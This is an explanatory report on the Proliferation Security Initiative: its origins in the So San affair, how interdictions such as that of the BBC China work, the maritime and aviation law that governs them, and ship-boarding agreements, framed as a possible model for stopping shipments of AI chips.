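# The Proliferation Security Initiative and its use as a model for interdicting AI chips

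## What the Proliferation Security Initiative is and why it was created

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a voluntary arrangement among more than a hundred states. Its members have promised to help interdict shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, and the materials for making either. Interdiction means stopping, searching or seizing a shipment on its way from supplier to buyer. The United States launched the PSI in 2003. It has no treaty or staff, and it gives its members no new legal powers. An interdiction that went wrong six months before the launch explains much of this unusual design.

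### The So San

In late 2002 American intelligence was tracking a freighter, the So San, that had left North Korea, apparently carrying missiles. Officials knew it was heading for the Middle East but, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2002), did not know who the buyer was. On 9 December, at Washington's request, Spanish warships on patrol in the Arabian Sea intercepted it. Spain's defence minister said the captain refused to halt, so the Spanish fired warning shots and put special forces aboard by helicopter and boat, VOA's *Spain Gives Details of Sosan Capture* (2002) reported. They found 15 Scud short-range ballistic missiles under sacks of cement, along with conventional warheads and containers of nitric acid, an oxidiser for rocket engines. The ship's manifest listed only the cement.

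Then Yemen claimed the missiles. PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Releases Yemeni Missile Shipment* (2002) quoted the country's foreign minister as saying that they belonged to the Yemeni army under contracts signed some time before. Vice President Dick Cheney and Secretary of State Colin Powell telephoned Yemen's leaders, and on 11 December the United States released the ship. Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* reports that the Scuds reached Yemen three days later.

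The boarding itself was lawful. On the high seas, a ship answers to its flag state, the state where it is registered, and other states' navies normally may not interfere with it. Ahlström (2005), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, lists the exceptions in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the main treaty on the subject. A warship may board a merchant ship on reasonable suspicion that it is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or has the same nationality as the warship. The So San flew no flag and its crew had obscured its name. Accounts differ on its nationality. Ahlström puts it on Cambodia's register, while the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) describes it as North Korean and says the boarding was legal because North Korea's registry contained no ship of that name. This disagreement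 hardly affects the legality of the boarding, which required only reasonable grounds for suspicion.

To keep the missiles, however, Spain or the United States needed a rule that made the cargo itself unlawful, and they could not find one. No treaty forbade North Korea to sell Scuds or Yemen to buy them. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their limits on missile exports, is voluntary, and neither country belonged to it. An earlier American administration had come to much the same view of the law in 1992, when two North Korean ships were carrying Scuds to Iran. The Spanish authorities apparently thought that the false manifest was reason enough to hold the ship. It might have been if the So San had been in a port. Ahlström recalls that in 1999 India confiscated undeclared missile goods from another North Korean freighter, the Ku Wol San, at an Indian port,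 and that Indian officials later said they would have let a properly declared cargo through.

National Review (2003) disputed this, arguing that the ship's behaviour, above all the missing flag and the refusal to stop, suggested that the North Koreans meant the Scuds for al Qaeda. Its argument drew on how courts have weighed evidence about captured cargoes, including that of the Bermuda, which carried Confederate souvenirs. But the law of contraband, which allows a state to seize goods on their way to an enemy, applies only in wartime, and Ahlström reports that legal experts rejected it as a basis for seizing these missiles.

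The decision was probably not based on law alone. Ari Fleischer, the White House spokesman, stressed that Yemen was a partner in the war on terrorism, and said that missiles on their way to a rogue regime "would have been a different matter". A shipment to Iraq, then under a UN arms embargo, would have been legally different too, but this is much less clear for other buyers. The remark suggests that Washington was also choosing not to quarrel with an ally.

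### From Krakow to Paris

The release was awkward because one day earlier the White House had published a national strategy on weapons of mass destruction that made interdiction a critical part of American policy. North Korea accused the United States of piracy and demanded compensation. The US government then held an internal "lessons learned" exercise. The National Institute Press' *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2009), a study by former senior officials who had helped set up the PSI, traces the initiative directly to that exercise.

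President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative at Wawel Castle in Krakow on 31 May 2003. In *Remarks by the President to the People of Poland* (2003), Bush said that when weapons of mass destruction are in transit, "we must have the means and authority to seize them". He said the United States and several allies had begun work on "new agreements" to search ships and aircraft and seize illegal weapons or missile technology.

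Taken literally, this promised new legal powers, but what followed was more modest. Eleven states (Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States) met in Madrid in June, in Brisbane in July and in Paris in September. In Madrid they agreed to assess what their existing laws allowed. In Brisbane they added that any action they took would be consistent with existing national and international law. While the plan was still taking shape, Boese reported in *U.S. Pushes Initiative to Block Shipments of WMD, Missiles* that Washington mainly wanted other countries to use existing law more aggressively. Ahlström sees the same shift, from recognizing that the law needed to change to looking for what states could do without changing it.

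So would the PSI have stopped the So San? The Congressional Research Service thinks it unclear. On the law as it stood in September 2003 the answer looks like no: with the same ship, the same stretch of sea and the same willing buyer, there would still have been no basis for seizure. What the founders could hope to change was where the next shipment would be caught. John Bolton, the under secretary of state who usually gets the credit for the idea, told Boese and Pomper, in *Interview With John Bolton*, that most interdictions would probably happen on national territory, where governments' powers are strongest. (Yemen, as it happens, later endorsed the PSI itself.)

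### What the goods are, and who already controlled them

A complete missile is easy to recognise, but much of what a weapons programme buys is dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The nitric acid on the So San is an example, since fertiliser makers use the same chemical in enormous quantities. Ahlström points out that the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons protect trade in dual-use goods for peaceful purposes, so a shipment of them does not break those treaties merely because a weapons programme could use them.

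Governments try to prevent proliferation mainly through export controls, national rules that require a licence to send listed goods abroad or re-export them. Voluntary groups of supplier states coordinate these rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use technology. Bolton argued for the PSI on the grounds that a black market was thriving despite these groups, and he presented it as an addition to export controls rather than a replacement.

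Interdiction is for shipments that get past export licensing. A licensing office can refuse an honest application and catch some dishonest ones, but it can do little about goods that have already left under false papers or that came from a country with weak controls. Transshipment, which means moving cargo through an intermediate port or country on its way to the final buyer, makes this worse because the exporting state sees only the first leg of the journey.

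### What states promise

At the Paris meeting the eleven states issued the Statement of Interdiction Principles, dated 4 September 2003. Publicly accepting it is all that a government has to do to become an endorsing state. It contains four commitments, which in plain words are these:

1. To take effective measures, alone or with other states, to interdict weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials on their way to or from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern".
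2. To exchange information about suspected shipments quickly, to protect the secrets that other states share, to devote resources to interdiction and to coordinate with one another.
3. To review their own laws and strengthen them where necessary, and to work towards stronger international law as well.
4. To take specific actions against suspect cargoes, as far as their national law permits and consistently with international law.

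Under the last of these, endorsing states will not carry such cargoes or let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. They will board and search ships flying their own flag when they have reasonable suspicion, and "seriously consider" letting other states do the same to those ships. They will stop and search suspect ships in their own ports and nearby waters. They will order suspect aircraft crossing their airspace to land for inspection, or refuse them passage in advance. They will also inspect suspect cargo at any of their ports or airfields used as transshipment points, and seize any such cargoes they find.

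The qualifications make this programme much weaker than it first appears. Ahlström observes that a flag state's promise to search its own ships adds nothing to the law, because it could always do so. A state that seriously considers a request and then refuses it has still kept its commitment. The drafters also included no right to board another state's ship on the high seas without consent, and Ahlström suggests they may have known that the legal case for such a right was too weak.

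The choice of targets is just as loose. A state is "of proliferation concern" if the participants in a particular interdiction decide that it is. In Brisbane, the eleven participants named North Korea and Iran. When Boese and Pomper asked about shipments to Israel, India and Pakistan, Bolton replied that the worry was rogue states and terrorist groups, and that nobody had tried to write an encyclopedic description of what the PSI would cover. Ahlström objects that this ignores which treaties the target has signed, so participants could treat a state as a proliferator for doing something it never agreed not to do. The objection seems legally correct, but a fixed list of targets and goods probably could not have kept up with buyers who change their routes and what they buy.

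### What it lacks, and why

The text uses the word "commitments" rather than "obligations", and a state can ignore it without breaking international law. The PSI also has no secretariat or budget of its own. About twenty of the more active states send officials to an informal Operational Experts Group, which plans exercises and meetings. The founders took some pride in this informality and called the PSI "an activity not an organization", a phrase the Arms Control Association repeats in *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*.

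Ahlström thinks the founders probably avoided a binding agreement because treaty talks are slow and parliaments often have to approve the outcome. The founders went from Krakow to the Paris text in barely three months. Bolton said he wanted operational capabilities, not "large diplomatic meetings". Other governments also worried about sovereignty and free passage at sea, which the Congressional Research Service gives as part of the reason the requirements for joining are so general.

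In November 2003, *"Legitimacy" in International Affairs* (Bolton 2003) rejected the idea that only the Security Council could grant the authority that the PSI needed. *Policing the Seas and Skies* (Byers 2003) warned of greater international instability if the United States succeeded in bringing a right of pre-emptive self-defence into the scheme. The United States did turn to the Council soon afterwards, during the negotiations over Resolution 1540, which in April 2004 obliged every state to control materials for weapons of mass destruction. American drafts called on states to interdict shipments if necessary, but China objected, and the final text refers instead to "cooperative action" against trafficking. A treaty with real boarding powers would have met the same objection, so the PSI's founders perhaps had less choice about its informal design than they suggested.

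The PSI has drawbacks. States don't have to take part in its activities, and a state that detains a ship pays for doing so. The Arms Control Association, in *Proliferation Security Initiative*, recommends dedicated funding partly to reimburse such states. The initiative's momentum also depends on who takes an interest. By 2009, even former officials who had helped create it saw signs of "initiative fatigue", writing for the National Institute Press. Participants had held nine exercises in 2004 but only five in 2008.

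In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama proposed turning the PSI into a "durable international institution". In 2011 the participants announced a programme for sharing interdiction tools, which came to include model laws and guides for identifying suspect goods. In 2013 representatives of 72 states met in Warsaw and pledged "more regular and robust" exercises, and 71 countries sent officials to a meeting in Washington in 2016. But in 2018 the Congressional Research Service found that the PSI still had no secretariat, no distinct funding and no legal duty to cooperate. The PSI has lasted without becoming the institution Obama proposed. Its *PSI Statements and Press Releases* include an exercise in France and regional meetings for the Balkan states and for the Nordic and Baltic states, all in 2025.

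### Why AI chips come into it

AI chips are processors for training or running large AI models in data centres, and chipmaking equipment means the machines, parts and servicing needed to make them. The comparison with weapons goods is natural because chips and machines must be physically moved from a supplier to a buyer, only a few firms can make the advanced ones, and a large AI project needs thousands of chips. If a coalition or a treaty banned such a project, its members could try to stop the hardware in transit.

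## How a suspect shipment is found, stopped and searched

In October 2003, a month after the Paris meeting, four governments worked together to take nuclear equipment, including centrifuge parts, off the BBC China, a cargo ship on its way to Libya. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The seller was the black-market network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who also supplied Iran and North Korea. Officials have said far more about this interdiction than they usually do, so it is a good case to follow from start to finish.

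The vast majority of PSI interdictions involve containers of dual-use goods sitting in a port, waiting for export or for transfer to another ship, according to Aaron Dunne's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2013). Dunne drew on experience as head of counter-proliferation policy at Britain's customs authority.

### Finding the shipment

To stop a shipment, officials need to know what it is, who is buying it and which ship or aircraft is carrying it. For a container ship, they also need to know which container to open. If their information does not match an entry on the ship's manifest, customs officers may be unable to find the right container before the ship sails.

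The information on the BBC China was exceptionally good. The CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory that made the parts, according to a press report carried by OODA Loop (2004). Five containers left Malaysia by sea in August 2003, and spy satellites followed them to Dubai. The network relabelled the parts there as "used machinery" and moved them to the BBC China. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* (2003) reported that American and British intelligence had identified the ship by late September.

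Agencies with good intelligence also have a reason not to act on it. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, describes the CIA's dilemma over Khan: whether to shut his network down early or keep watching to learn who else belonged to it. Seizing the cargo on the BBC China would show Khan that he had been watched. So just before the seizure, President Bush and George Tenet, the CIA's director, met Pakistan's president in New York, and Tenet showed him Pakistani nuclear drawings that the CIA had stolen back from Khan. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* counts the BBC China's cargo as the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory. Watching for so long may have let the first three through, although the agencies may not have known about them in time to stop them.

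### Finding a reason to stop it

Knowing that a cargo is meant for a weapons programme doesn't necessarily give anyone the power to stop it, as the So San affair showed. Officials therefore look for any lawful ground to do so, which the Congressional Research Service calls the "broken tail-light scenario". A police officer who suspects a driver of something serious may pull the car over for a faulty light. With a ship, the fault might be a missing flag, a false customs declaration or the lack of an export licence.

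A minor fault may not justify everything officials want to do. Dunne doubts, for instance, that checking the So San's nationality could justify searching its hold. Smugglers also learn to correct the faults that give officials a reason to stop them. By 2009, the former officials writing for the National Institute Press saw smugglers giving up stateless ships and avoiding the ports and territorial waters of PSI members.

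The Statement of Interdiction Principles refers to cargoes that states "reasonably" suspect, but it doesn't define how much suspicion is reasonable. In some countries the enforcement agency will act only on evidence of an actual offence, which is a much stricter standard. Many countries also don't require a licence for goods in transit, unless the goods break UN sanctions or are going to a weapons programme. An official there could be fairly sure that something was wrong but have no offence to cite.

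### Asking another government

The government that learns of a suspect shipment often cannot act on the information itself, so it asks one that can, usually giving details of the companies or people connected with the cargo. Dunne notes that most of these requests go through existing intelligence, diplomatic or police channels. The receiving government has to decide whether the suspicion is strong enough and get people to the right place, perhaps before the ship leaves port. If the sender holds back details to protect a source, the case may look too weak to act on. The receiving government may also decide that the political risk is too great.

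Most interdictions involve only two or three governments. The PSI has no body that identifies shipments or votes on what to do about them. One official told the National Institute Press that its interdictions are "multinational, not multilateral". One state has the information, another controls the port, and sometimes a third is involved because the ship flies its flag or the goods came from its territory. Including more governments would increase the risk of a leak and, in most cases, wouldn't add any power to act. According to Dunne, even the members of the Operational Experts Group usually don't hear about one another's interdictions. Partners don't have to be endorsing states. For example, the United States has asked China, which has never endorsed the PSI, about North Korean flights to Iran through Chinese airspace.

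### Why it usually happens in port

Dunne calls boardings by marines in the open ocean extremely rare, although they are the popular picture of the PSI. Few states have the ships for them, and a boarding is usually unlawful without the flag state's consent. Even with consent, the boarding party may be unable to reach the suspect container on a loaded ship, let alone open and search it at sea, and the manifest is unlikely to establish what is inside.

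In a port, customs officers have cranes to unload the container and legal authority under their own country's law. Cargo in transshipment is the easiest to stop because it has already come off the first ship and is waiting on the quay or in a warehouse for the second. Officers can examine it there without delaying either ship. Dunne observes that they can therefore act on a lower level of suspicion, and that a mistake has less serious consequences for them. Cargo that stays on board during a port call is harder to stop. Officers have to find the container and unload it within the ship's schedule, and in many countries they can do so only if the cargo seems to break UN sanctions.

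Aircraft leave even less time to act. A state cannot search a plane in flight, so it can refuse it passage, make it land for inspection or, in an extreme case, send fighters to force it down. Turkey once let an Iranian cargo plane bound for Syria cross its airspace on condition that it stopped at Diyarbakir, where the authorities found small arms and ammunition. States seldom require such landings, partly because the other country can retaliate against their flights.

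All of this depends on the ship calling somewhere helpful. Once a cargo reaches the buyer's own territory, interdiction is over.

### Diverting the BBC China

The BBC China was heading for Libya, so it had to be stopped before it reached port. At the beginning of October the United States and Britain approached Germany, where the ship's owner was based, and Italy, which had a suitable port. The owner agreed to divert the ship, and it changed course shortly after leaving the Suez Canal. HeraldNet reported that it was then less than two days from docking in Libya. An American warship escorted it to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. On 3 October it was in Taranto, in southern Italy.

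The National Institute Press and Tobey describe the ship as German-flagged, but Dunne says it flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda. If Dunne is right, Germany had no special authority over the ship at sea, only influence over a German company. Dunne uses the case to show that diversion can work without any legal power to order it. Few flag states have that power over their ships anyway. The usual practice is to ask the flag state for permission to board and the owner for agreement to divert.

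An owner can refuse. A legitimate shipping company has good reasons to cooperate, since it probably didn't know what was in the containers and doesn't want a reputation for carrying bomb parts, but an owner who is knowingly involved has no such reasons. If the owner refuses and the ship passes through the Suez Canal, the authorities there may be able to delay it and find grounds for boarding it because the canal is so heavily regulated, according to the Congressional Research Service.

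### Opening the containers

At Taranto, the authorities removed five 40-foot containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts. Tobey says the manifest listed the parts as "used machine parts". Such a description can mislead a customs officer because centrifuge parts look like machine parts. Somebody who knows the equipment has to examine it, and even correctly identifying dual-use goods may not settle whether the sale was legal.

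Even with a spy in the factory and satellites overhead, some of the equipment got through. Another consignment of centrifuge parts reached Libya in March 2004, after the country had given up its weapons programmes. Libya itself disclosed the delivery. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, reported that the authorities who seized the BBC China had missed it, according to Business Recorder. That account traces the parts to Turkey, while the Mail & Guardian traces them to Malaysia.

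### What happens to the goods, and who pays

Italy handed the seized cargo to the United States and let the ship go. In a more ordinary case, Dunne expects the port state to try to send the goods back to the country they came from, where the exporter probably broke the law and prosecutors have the best chance of a conviction. The ship and crew usually continue their voyage if nobody suspects the shipping company.

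The few other cases that American officials have described fit this pattern. In 2008 they briefly described five from the previous three years, in accounts that the National Institute Press reproduces. In February 2007 port authorities in an unnamed country seized eight vibration test systems and eight humidity chambers bound for Syria, which could have used them to test missile components, and returned them to the United States. In two other cases, steel plates and a rocket-fuel ingredient bound for Iran went back to the countries that had sent them. In the remaining two, a European government refused an export licence and another country refused to let a Syrian plane fly over. None of the five descriptions mentions a boarding at sea.

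Unloading, storing and testing a cargo costs money, and the larger worry is stopping the wrong one. Dunne reports that in a number of participating states the enforcement agency is liable for the costs if the goods turn out not to have broken any national control. A customs office in such a state pays for stopping an innocent shipment but may never learn that it let a guilty one through. This liability affects the officials whom the PSI most often needs. Dunne finds that it has made agencies in many states reluctant to look for suspect cargoes, and that governments rarely think about it when they endorse the PSI.

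### Was the BBC China a PSI operation?

The US government confirmed the seizure on 31 December 2003, nearly three months afterwards, and immediately credited the PSI. A State Department spokesman said it showed that the initiative was "robust, producing results". In a fact sheet reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (2004), the White House said that German and Italian authorities had stopped the ship "as part of the PSI". Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, and John Bolton repeated the claim during 2004.

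In May 2005 John Wolf, who had been assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the operation, contradicted them. He told Boese, in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and had grown out of earlier efforts to track Khan's network. A foreign official who knew the operation said it was "in the spirit of PSI, but it was not a PSI operation". By the end of that month Rice, now secretary of state, was saying only that the PSI had provided the "framework for action", and her spokesman explained that other efforts had contributed too. Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary, thought the question could not be answered and called counting successful operations a "bizarre measure of success".

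Robert Joseph, Bolton's successor, revived the claim in July 2006, when he chose the BBC China as his example of what the PSI had achieved, as Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Results Obscure* reported. The National Institute Press study, which has a preface by Joseph, calls the case the best-known PSI interdiction. It offers some evidence that the PSI deserves credit. A German official said that Berlin had not needed any particular process to decide on the request, because it had just committed itself in Paris to exactly this sort of action. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the secret talks with Libya, told Tobey that the PSI was "the reason they were able to put that ship into harbor".

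Both sides can be mostly right, because they are talking about different steps. The intelligence did not come from the PSI, since the hunt for Khan's network began years earlier. The PSI could have helped Germany and Italy agree more quickly, and the German official's account makes that quite plausible. But the ship would probably have gone to Taranto without the PSI, perhaps after more discussion and with less time to spare. Germany and Italy were close allies of the United States, the evidence was strong, and Germany had stopped suspect shipments before 2003.

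### What the PSI itself adds

If the PSI mainly helps governments agree to requests quickly, much depends on preparation. Ahlström records that participants at a March 2004 meeting in Lisbon asked prospective members to name a contact point for interdiction requests, report on their laws and say which ships, aircraft or agencies they could contribute. Having a name and telephone number can save hours of working out which ministry to call. In 2007 New Zealand published a *Model National Response Plan*, a short handbook on how a government might organise its response to a request.

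The tool-sharing programme of 2011 has the ungainly name Critical Capabilities and Practices. It covers four areas:

- laws that prohibit proliferation-related conduct
- inspecting cargo and identifying goods
- seizing goods and disposing of them
- making decisions rapidly

These correspond closely to the points at which an interdiction can fail. The model laws give a customs service an offence to cite, and the commodity guides help its officers tell a centrifuge part from a used machine part. But each government has to adopt the law and train the officers itself. Two years into the programme, Dunne could find no discernible contribution to the PSI's work and no coherent plan for carrying the programme out. Few members of the Operational Experts Group had shared any tools. Some progress followed, and officials presented a toolkit at an exercise in Miami in January 2014, according to the Nuclear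 Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation.

### Exercises

Exercises are the PSI's most visible activity. Some are live, with real ships or aircraft. Others are command-post or tabletop exercises, in which officials work through a scenario and decide what they would do.

In August 2005, Singapore hosted Deep Sabre, a live exercise with about 2,000 people from 13 countries, ten ships and six maritime patrol aircraft. A vessel called the Avatar played a merchant ship carrying dual-use chemicals. The participants first found the ship in the South China Sea and tracked it, then asked its master to divert to port for a search. When the master refused, they asked the flag state, which agreed to let them stop the ship and take it to Singapore.

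Singapore's naval divers boarded the Avatar first and secured it. Singaporean specialists in chemical, biological and radiological hazards then made a preliminary search with Japanese coast guards and Australian customs officers. When they found signs of suspicious cargo, the ships escorted the Avatar to Singapore, where civilian agencies took over and searched it in detail. Teams also practised searching containers at a scanning station in the port.

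The exercise's script covered most of the sequence, including the handover from sailors to customs officers, which is easy to get wrong. The script also required the flag state to consent. An exercise can teach people to work together and show governments which of their procedures are too slow, but it is a poor test of whether a real government would take the political risk or whether its customs service would agree to pay.

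Dunne makes a different complaint, that too many exercises rehearse operations at sea. Participants held 13 exercises by the end of 2004, and seven of them concerned ships at sea. In 2012 the US Navy led three of the four live exercises. Dunne prefers a tabletop exercise held in Dubai that March, in which officials dealt with a single container in a port and no military forces took part. That is much closer to what most members will have to do. Naval exercises attract publicity and may deter smugglers, but they probably do little to help an official who has to decide by the evening whether to hold a container.

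More recent exercises mix the two. Since 2014, Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States have taken turns hosting an exercise in the Asia-Pacific region every year except 2020. The eleventh, Pacific Shield 25, brought experts from 26 countries to Tokyo from 2 to 4 December 2025. According to AIDN's *APER Joint Statement*, Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces practised off the Boso Peninsula, while Japan's coast guard, customs service, police and foreign ministry ran port exercises in Tokyo Bay. Participants also held a tabletop exercise and discussed cryptocurrency payments and technology transfers that involve no physical shipment. At the end, New Zealand announced that it would host the next exercise, Exercise Maru, in 2026.

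## When the law lets a state stop a ship or an aircraft

In the Deep Sabre exercise, the other navies needed the flag state's permission to stop the Avatar at sea, but once it was in port, Singapore's officers could search it under their own law. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a state generally has the most power over foreign ships in its own ports, less along its coast and very little on the open ocean. Civil aircraft come under the Convention on International Civil Aviation (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, which gives the state they are flying over much more power.

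### In port

A state's ports are part of its internal waters, where it is sovereign much as it is on land. When a foreign merchant ship enters port, the authorities may board it, open its cargo and seize whatever national law allows. Article 25 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea also lets a state act earlier, in its coastal waters, against a ship that is heading for one of its ports and breaking the conditions of entry. A government that requires an accurate cargo declaration before arrival could therefore stop a ship that has sent a false one.

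The port state also keeps its powers for a while after the ship leaves. It may still make arrests on board while the ship passes through its coastal waters on the way out. If the ship has broken local law and flees to the open ocean, government vessels may chase it there, provided they begin the chase close to the coast, signal the ship to stop and pursue it without interruption. They must end the chase once the ship enters the coastal waters of its own country or a third country.

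International law is therefore rarely the obstacle in port. More often nothing about the cargo is illegal under the port state's own law.

### Along the coast

The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast and belongs to the coastal state, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through it. Passage is innocent if it does not harm the "peace, good order or security" of the coastal state. The Convention lists harmful activities, including threats of force, spying, weapons practice and unloading goods in breach of customs rules. Carrying a dangerous cargo is not on the list. Article 23 implies that ships carrying nuclear or other inherently dangerous substances can be in innocent passage, as long as they have the right documents and take special precautions.

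A state that wants to stop centrifuge parts passing its coast therefore has to rely on the law's general wording and argue that the cargo threatens its own security. A neighbour of the buyer can make that argument more easily than a country thousands of miles away. The state also cannot discriminate against ships based on their cargo's origin or destination, so a standing order to search everything bound for Iran would be hard to defend without a UN resolution.

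Criminal law gives the coastal state only a little more power to act. Under Article 27, police should not investigate crimes on board a passing ship unless the crime affects the coastal state or disturbs its peace, the captain or the flag state asks for help, or the case involves illegal drugs. There is no similar exception for weapons. If the crime took place before the ship entered the territorial sea, and the ship is only passing through from a foreign port, the police generally may not act. A prosecutor could argue that carrying the goods is a crime that continues throughout the voyage, but this is not a settled rule.

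States that endorse the Proliferation Security Initiative have promised to stop and search suspect ships in their territorial seas. That promise would go beyond what the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows if the states had not also said they would act consistently with international law.

In straits used for international navigation, the coastal state usually has less power still. Ships and aircraft there have a right of transit passage, which the neighbouring states may not hamper or suspend. Further out, a state may claim a contiguous zone of up to 24 miles, where it can enforce its customs laws, but only to prevent or punish offences in its own territory or territorial sea. The exclusive economic zone, which can reach 200 miles, gives it rights over fish, oil and other resources but not over passing cargo, and Article 58 applies the high-seas rules on boarding there.

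### On the high seas

Under Article 92 of the Convention, a ship on the high seas is subject to the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state. Article 110 contains the short list of exceptions that mattered in the So San affair, which includes piracy and statelessness but not carrying weapons of mass destruction. Even for drug smuggling, a flag state may ask other states for help with its own ships, but they have no right to board uninvited.

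Where an exception applies, the warship may send a boat under an officer's command to check the ship's papers, and may search further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation. The article also exempts "powers conferred by treaty", so states can agree to wider boarding rights among themselves.

Statelessness is probably the most useful exception for interdiction, because smugglers have reasons to hide a ship's identity. A ship that switches between two or more flags for convenience can also count as stateless. However, the right to board a stateless ship does not clearly include a right to seize it or its cargo. The Convention expressly allows any state to seize a pirate ship and the property on board, but it has no similar article for stateless ships. American courts have tended to hold that any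 country may apply its own law to a stateless ship, because no government protects it. Some lawyers think the boarding state needs a further link to the ship or the offence. On either view, that state still needs a law that the shipment violates.

Warships have complete immunity on the high seas from every state but their own, and so do ships that a government uses only for non-commercial service. Even in the territorial sea, the coastal state can do little about a warship that ignores its rules except tell it to leave. It's debatable whether a state-owned freighter delivering missiles for cash is on non-commercial service, so a government that sells weapons through a state shipping line may have less protection than one that uses its navy.

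### In the air

Every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its land and territorial sea, and aircraft have no general right of innocent passage through it. Scheduled airlines need permission to enter. Charter and other unscheduled flights from countries in the Chicago Convention may generally cross without prior permission, but the state they fly over can require them to land. Article 3 *bis*, an amendment in force since 1998, also lets a state order a civil aircraft to land, and requires the pilot to obey, if the aircraft is flying without authority or the state reasonably believes it is serving a purpose contrary to the Convention's aims.

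Under Article 16, officials may search an aircraft when it lands or departs, provided that they don't delay it unreasonably. The cargo must comply with local customs law, which also provides any power to seize it. Article 35 forbids airlines to carry munitions of war over a country without its permission, and lets each country decide what counts as munitions. A government could perhaps include missile parts in its definition, which would make it an offence to fly them over its territory without permission, but including ordinary dual-use goods would be harder to justify.

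States may not, however, use weapons against civil aircraft in flight or endanger the people on board when intercepting one, so a pilot who illegally ignores an order to land may well reach the destination. The coastal state's powers also end at the outer edge of its territorial sea. Beyond that, a civil aircraft is mainly under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, and other states have no equivalent of the right to board a suspect ship.

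Military, customs and police aircraft are outside most of these rules. In the summer of 2002 a Pakistani C-130, a military transport plane, collected a shipment of missiles in North Korea. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the PSI could not have stopped it, because the initiative covers only commercial transport. That is right about searching or seizing the plane, but any government whose territory it needed to cross could have lawfully turned it away, because Article 3 of the Chicago Convention forbids military aircraft to cross another country without its permission. That government would have had to know about the flight and be willing to offend Pakistan.

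### The ship-boarding agreements

Since the flag state's consent settles most questions at sea, the United States has tried to arrange it in advance. It has signed ship-boarding agreements, bilateral treaties that set a quick procedure for asking permission, with eleven countries:

- Panama, the Marshall Islands and Liberia in 2004
- Croatia, Cyprus and Belize in 2005
- Malta and Mongolia in 2007
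- the Bahamas in 2008
- Antigua and Barbuda and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2010

Nearly all of these are flags of convenience, registries that accept ships whose owners have no real link with the country. Owners usually choose them for lower costs or lighter rules. The choice of these countries makes sense. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2018 that Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands were the three largest flags by tonnage, and that more than 70% of commercial ships flew the flag of a country other than their owner's. It also cites a 2012 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which estimated that flag-of-convenience ships accounted for over 70% of reported sea transfers of destabilising military equipment, dual-use goods and drugs over two decades.

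The U.S. Department of State modelled the agreements on ones it already used against drug smuggling. They are reciprocal, so Belize's coast guard could in theory ask to search an American freighter. The text that the U.S. Department of State published as *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005) sets out the following procedure:

1. American officers suspect a ship in international waters that claims to be Belizean. They send Belize's coast guard the ship's name, position and route, along with the basis for their suspicion.
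2. Belize acknowledges the request within two hours. It then has another two hours to answer.
3. If Belize confirms that the ship is on its register, it can search the ship itself, let the Americans do so, join them or refuse. It can also ask for more information or more time.
4. If Belize doesn't answer, the Americans contact it to find out why. If they can't reach anyone, they may board to check the ship's papers. If the papers show that the ship is Belizean, the agreement treats Belize as having consented to a search.

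The two-hour limit is thus less strict than it sounds, at least for Belize. Under the stricter agreements with Liberia and Panama, two hours of silence count as consent, according to the Arms Control Association. A flag state can still refuse under any of these arrangements, but it has to do so quickly and in its own name, which is awkward for a government that has endorsed the PSI.

Permission to search a ship does not include permission to keep its cargo. If the Americans find weapons goods on a Belizean ship, they may hold the ship, cargo and crew only while they wait for Belize's instructions. Belize has the right to seize the cargo, prosecute the crew and dispose of the goods under its own laws, though it may give forfeited cargo to the United States. So a flag state that has no suitable law, or is unwilling to use one, can agree to a search and then let the cargo go.

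The agreement also covers only the "illicit" transport of such goods, but does not define the word. If the So San had flown Belize's flag in 2005, the Americans could have searched it much more easily, but they would still have had to explain why a sale that both governments had approved was illicit.

### The MV Light

The Belize agreement was tested on 26 May 2011, when the USS McCampbell, an American destroyer, intercepted the MV Light in international waters south of Shanghai. The ship was registered in Belize but had a North Korean owner and crew, and American officials suspected it was carrying missile technology to Myanmar. Belize quickly agreed to a search. According to Euan Graham, in RSIS's *Maritime Counter-Proliferation* (2011), the Americans then asked four times for permission to board. The North Korean crew refused each time, claiming to be carrying industrial chemicals to Bangladesh.

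The McCampbell followed the Light for several days while diplomats lobbied countries farther along its route. Singapore and Malaysia reportedly promised to detain the ship if it entered one of their ports. The Light turned back just before the Strait of Malacca and went home without being searched.

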